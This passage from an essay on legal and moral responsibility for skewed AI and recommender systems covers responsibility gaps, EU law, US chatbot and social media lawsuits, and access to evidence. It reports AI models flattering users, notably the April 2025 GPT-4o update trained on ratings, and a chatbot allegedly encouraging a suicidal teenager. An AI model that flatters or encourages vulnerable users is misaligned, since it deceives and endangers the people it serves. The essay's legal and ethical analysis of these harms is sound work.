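The GPT-4o update of April 2025 fits Nissenbaum's description, because every team could truthfully report that its change had tested well. But somebody also approved the combination, and an organization can decide in advance that this person will answer for it. OpenAI promised something similar after the update. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch and treat problems of personality or reliability as reasons to block the launch. Nissenbaum's remedies included clear standards of care for programmers and strict liability, which makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody can prove negligence.

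Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody is responsible for some of the behavior a machine learns after it leaves the factory. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can control it and predict what it will do. But a machine that keeps learning can acquire behavior that neither of them chose or could have predicted. Matthias argued that it would be unjust to blame them for that behavior, and that the machine itself can't bear blame.

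One reply to Matthias is that the maker controls whether to release a machine it can't predict. Another is that the maker needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not the particular instance, just as a dog's owner knows that dogs bite without knowing whom theirs will bite. This second reply is especially strong for skews, because a skew is a rate over many outputs. A developer can't predict which user will get the next flattering answer, but it can estimate how often the model will flatter users by testing 10,000 prompts before release. Matthias's argument is stronger when a skew develops after release, through a feedback loop that no earlier test could have covered. Even then, the developer becomes responsible once it learns of the skew, because leaving it in place is a decision.

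*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes the loss of blame from the loss of explanation, public accountability and a sense of duty to prevent harm. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because an insurance fund could compensate everyone a skewed system injures without anyone explaining why the system behaved as it did.

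### Does the system only reflect its users?

Companies often respond to complaints about a skew by pointing to their users. Their moral argument is that adults are entitled to decide what to watch and whom to argue with, and that blaming an algorithm for every unattractive choice denies them credit for their own decisions. There is also factual support for pointing to users. The YouTube experiment with counterfactual bots found that heavy viewers of far-right channels mostly watched videos that were more partisan than those the recommender alone would have led them to.

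But users send a company many different signals, such as replies, viewing time and survey answers, and the company decides which of them count. Three feeds, each built on one of these signals, would all reflect the user but would differ from one another. OpenAI accepted this point after the GPT-4o update, which had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. It wrote that user feedback was critical to its decisions, but "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

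A company can partly test this dispute by changing the signal while keeping the same users. If the skew disappears, the choice of signal was necessary for it. If the skew survives every reasonable choice of signal, the company has a stronger case that the skew reflects demand. In the comparison of Twitter timelines, ranking by stated preference instead of engagement reduced anger, so the company's choice of signal was partly responsible for the anger. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so users' tastes better explain those.

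A company may still be responsible for a skew that accurately reflects what users want, just as a bar can be responsible for serving a visibly drunk customer who asks for another drink. The people whose preferences shape a system may also not be the people it harms. For example, a model might learn to flatter from millions of users who enjoy it, then flatter someone who is experiencing a delusion.

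### European law

European law mostly avoids the question of whether a system only mirrors its users by giving companies duties that apply whoever started the problem. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. At least once a year, they must assess systemic risks, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, minors and mental health. The duty covers risks from the design of the service and "from the use made of" it, so a company can't leave out a risk by attributing it to users.

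Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, and lists testing and adapting recommender systems among the examples. Attribution matters again here, because a measure aimed at the wrong cause is unlikely to be effective. If extreme videos spread mainly through subscriptions and searches, changing the recommendations will do little to reduce their spread. However many people use a chatbot, the act applies to it only if the Commission has designated it or it is part of a designated service, as Grok is on X.

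Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take measures against any such loops.

Article 15(4) applies only to high-risk systems, which include those that companies and governments use in hiring, education, credit and policing, but not ordinary chatbots or social media feeds. A developer could argue that a model with frozen weights doesn't continue to learn, even if its outputs help train the next version. On that reading, the provision wouldn't cover a loop like the one that spread goblins through ChatGPT, even in a high-risk product. A regulator could answer that the system on the market is the product as a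 whole, which does learn from one version to the next.

No developer has to comply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, and moved the start date for stand-alone systems to December 2, 2027, according to National Law Review. Systems built into other regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2, 2028 (Data Protection Report, 2026).

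The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, counts software as a product and lets people claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. Someone whose only complaint is that a feed leans toward one party cannot claim under it. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive continues to cover older products.

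Article 7 requires a court deciding whether a product is defective to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm it causes. This is close to a direct answer to Matthias, at least on who should compensate those harmed.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they released the product. Article 11 removes this defense when the defect comes from software, updates or a related service under the manufacturer's control. A developer that retrains its model every month would therefore struggle to blame a skew on what happened after the sale. It could still escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, but since the GPT-4o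 episode, that would be hard to argue about flattery learned from users' ratings.

Under Article 13 of the directive, a court may reduce compensation when the injured person was also at fault, but not because a third party contributed. If a skewed chatbot and other people's trolling together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount.

### The user-misuse defense in the United States

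The American argument over users' responsibility has advanced furthest in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued that August. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents argue that ChatGPT was a defective product that failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

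In its November 2025 answer, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI argued that Raine had caused or contributed to the harm by misusing ChatGPT or using it in unauthorized or unforeseeable ways. TechSpot adds that OpenAI's terms of service prohibit users from asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It wrote that Raine had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

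The misuse defense is separate from the denial of causation. California's standard jury instructions treat misuse as a complete defense only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. A ban in the terms of service may hurt this defense as much as it helps, because it shows that the company thought of the use. Three weeks after Raine's death, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. That statement will make it harder to call such use unforeseeable in later cases.

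The 100 referrals are weak evidence about causation without the rest of the conversation, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still encourage someone on other occasions. To assess causation, we need to compare the chatbot's replies with what a differently designed chatbot would have done with the same messages. The sycophantic update of late April can't have played any part, because OpenAI released it after Raine had died, so the plaintiffs have to show a defect in an earlier version.

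No jury has to decide these questions soon. On February 3, a San Francisco Superior Court judge coordinated *Raine* with 11 similar cases, over the objection of Raine's father, and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned (*Order Re*, 2026). The lawyers who asked for coordination listed persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms and heightened sycophancy among the alleged design defects. Their list includes both parts of the serving layer and model behaviors, which a trial might have to separate.

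In October 2026, private plaintiffs filed four more suits that their lawyers expected to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week, citing sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to build dependency. Outside California's state courts, a federal judge refused in April to dismiss or pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in a murder and suicide (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In a Florida case about a mass shooting, OpenAI has argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In *Raine*, by contrast, its defense rests mainly on the user's conduct and on causation.

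### The social media design trials

Thousands of plaintiffs have sued social media companies over features that they say addict children. Bloomberg Law's *Social media giants must stand trial* (2025) reports that a Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, sent the first of these claims to juries in November 2025. This focus on features suits product liability law. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), courts now tend to ask whether a particular feature works like the warnings, defaults and safeguards that courts already evaluate under that law, rather than whether software in general is a product.

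In the first trial, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. won a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google, and Meta is appealing. Bansal (2026) reports in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* that more of the test cases have since settled than have reached trial. A July trial never took place because three companies settled and the plaintiff dropped the case against Meta. A trial of two teenagers' claims was due to open in early November, but Snap, the last defendant, settled that Monday.

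Gregory Dickinson, a law professor whom Bansal interviewed, thinks the companies have decent defenses on causation, since it is hard for a plaintiff to show that a specific feature caused her harm. Part of the difficulty is that in most American civil cases, a plaintiff has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. In the earlier example of the chatbot with three changes, 14% of chats were flagged in December. The rate would have been 6% with the old model and 9% with memory switched off. If none of the changes ever prevented a flag, the new model was necessary for 8 out of every 14 flagged chats (57%), and memory was necessary for 5 out of 14 (36%).

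Someone with a single flagged chat, and no further evidence about it, could show that the new model was more likely than not necessary for it. No one could show this about memory, so if all the affected users sued separately over memory, all would lose, even though memory was necessary for more than a third of their flagged chats. Proving that a flagged chat led to an injury would be a separate step.

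A state doesn't have to prove its case one user at a time, which may be one reason states have won larger sums. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to restrict teenagers' use of its apps in a settlement with 52 state and territorial attorneys general (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). The Associated Press puts the maximum at $18 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. New Mexico had already won at trial in March, when a jury found thousands of violations and imposed a $375 million penalty. A judge added $567 million in August and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

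Settlements leave the question of causes open. Courts chose the early cases as a sample, to show how juries would decide and what the other cases might be worth. Eric Goldman, another law professor, told Bansal that the sample can't serve this purpose if the parties keep withdrawing from it. The cases that remain may also be unusual, since companies have more reason to settle the ones they expect to lose.

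### Whose speech is a recommendation?

Under Section 230 of a 1996 federal law, an online service isn't the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provides. Platforms have long used it to defeat suits over users' posts. Courts disagree about whether it also covers a platform's decision to recommend a post.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia considered the case of a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting a dangerous challenge from a video TikTok had recommended. It held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the federal appeals court in Richmond held that Section 230 did protect Meta's arrangement of other people's posts, because it was part of ordinary publishing.

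The Philadelphia court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court described a platform's selection of posts under its own standards as protected expression. But the Supreme Court did not address feeds that "respond solely to how users act online". The claim that a system only reflects its users therefore supports a defense under Section 230, because the content and the demand both come from other people, but it weakens the company's position under the First Amendment, because a feed that doesn't express the company's views may not be speech.

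The second dispute is now at issue in a challenge to a California law that bars companies from giving children algorithmic feeds without a parent's consent. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge again refused to block the law, and told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting aren't protected speech. The ruling doesn't resolve the appeals courts' disagreement over Section 230.

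Evidence about what caused a skew could help decide such cases. A feed looks more like a company's own speech if the company set the multipliers in its ranking to promote certain views than if a model learned the same lean from clicks. A chatbot's developer has a weaker claim to Section 230 protection because the model composes the replies, though it may repeat what it found in a search.

### Who holds the evidence

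The company suspected of causing a skew is often the one best able to run the tests that would settle the question. Only xAI could run ablations on the system behind Grok's July posts, and only OpenAI could retrain GPT-4o without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each company published a conclusion, but neither published enough for outsiders to repeat the work. A company in this position has reason to publish tests that clear it and to avoid tests that might not. Its opponents have the opposite incentive, but much less access to the system.

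Better logs would help with the tests that don't require retraining. To replay a disputed conversation, an investigator needs the exact model version, the system prompt, the contents of memory, any retrieved documents and the sampling settings. The company also has to keep the old weights. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) proposes a record with minimum fields at every stage, from the source data through each output and action to the feedback it produces. With such a record, an investigator could check whether a disputed answer had entered the next model's training data.

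The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and developers generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. Six months is long enough to investigate a sudden fault but too short to trace a feedback loop that runs over several versions. The act's preamble also links the monitoring of products after sale to systems that keep learning, and calls for reports of serious incidents (artificialintelligenceact.eu), but a slow drift toward flattery may never produce a recognizable incident. Keeping logs longer would increase the privacy risk, because the chats most useful for attribution are often the most private. Keeping monthly rates for everyone and full records only for disputed cases would reduce that risk.

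Disclosure rules give outsiders access to evidence that already exists. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, and detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. Regulators can also require a platform to explain how its recommender works and was tested. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

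Access to exposure logs would let researchers see which posts each user received, information missing from panels that record only what people watched. They would still need the platform's help, or a court order, to replay those users' histories through the platform's model under different ranking settings.

In American lawsuits, the equivalent is discovery, which requires each side to hand over relevant documents. Chambers notes that these can cover design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments, even in cases the company eventually wins. Much of this material becomes public only at trial. Sarah Gardner, a critic of Snap who runs a child safety group, told Bansal that the company settled to keep thousands of documents from coming out. Whatever Snap's reasons, a settlement can leave researchers with no more evidence than they had before the suit.

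The burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing. The injured person usually has to prove both the defect and its effect, so gaps in the record favor the company. The new Product Liability Directive eases this burden. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, Article 9 allows a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

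A presumption like this would change a developer's incentive to test. Suppose a developer can replay a disputed conversation through its previous model for a few hundred dollars. Under the usual rule, it is better off not running the test, because a bad result would hurt it and the claimant can't run the test. If the court will presume a causal link unless the developer runs the test, a developer that expects to be cleared will run it, and a refusal becomes a reason for suspicion.

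The directive's disclosure rule covers only evidence that the manufacturer already has. A court can make a company compile its existing records, but the article doesn't oblige it to train a second model without a suspect reward signal. A company that never ran this ablation has no results from it to disclose. The presumption for complex cases partly fills this gap, though the claimant still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. In 2022 the Commission proposed a further presumption of causation for fault-based AI claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

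Shifting the burden of proof too far would make companies pay for skews that their users caused. It would also hurt small developers most, because a second training run may cost them more than the claim. A court could limit the presumption to tests that only the defendant can run and that cost little compared with the harm. Replaying a conversation with memory switched off would usually qualify. Retraining a large model would make sense only in a case that affects many people, such as a suit by a state.
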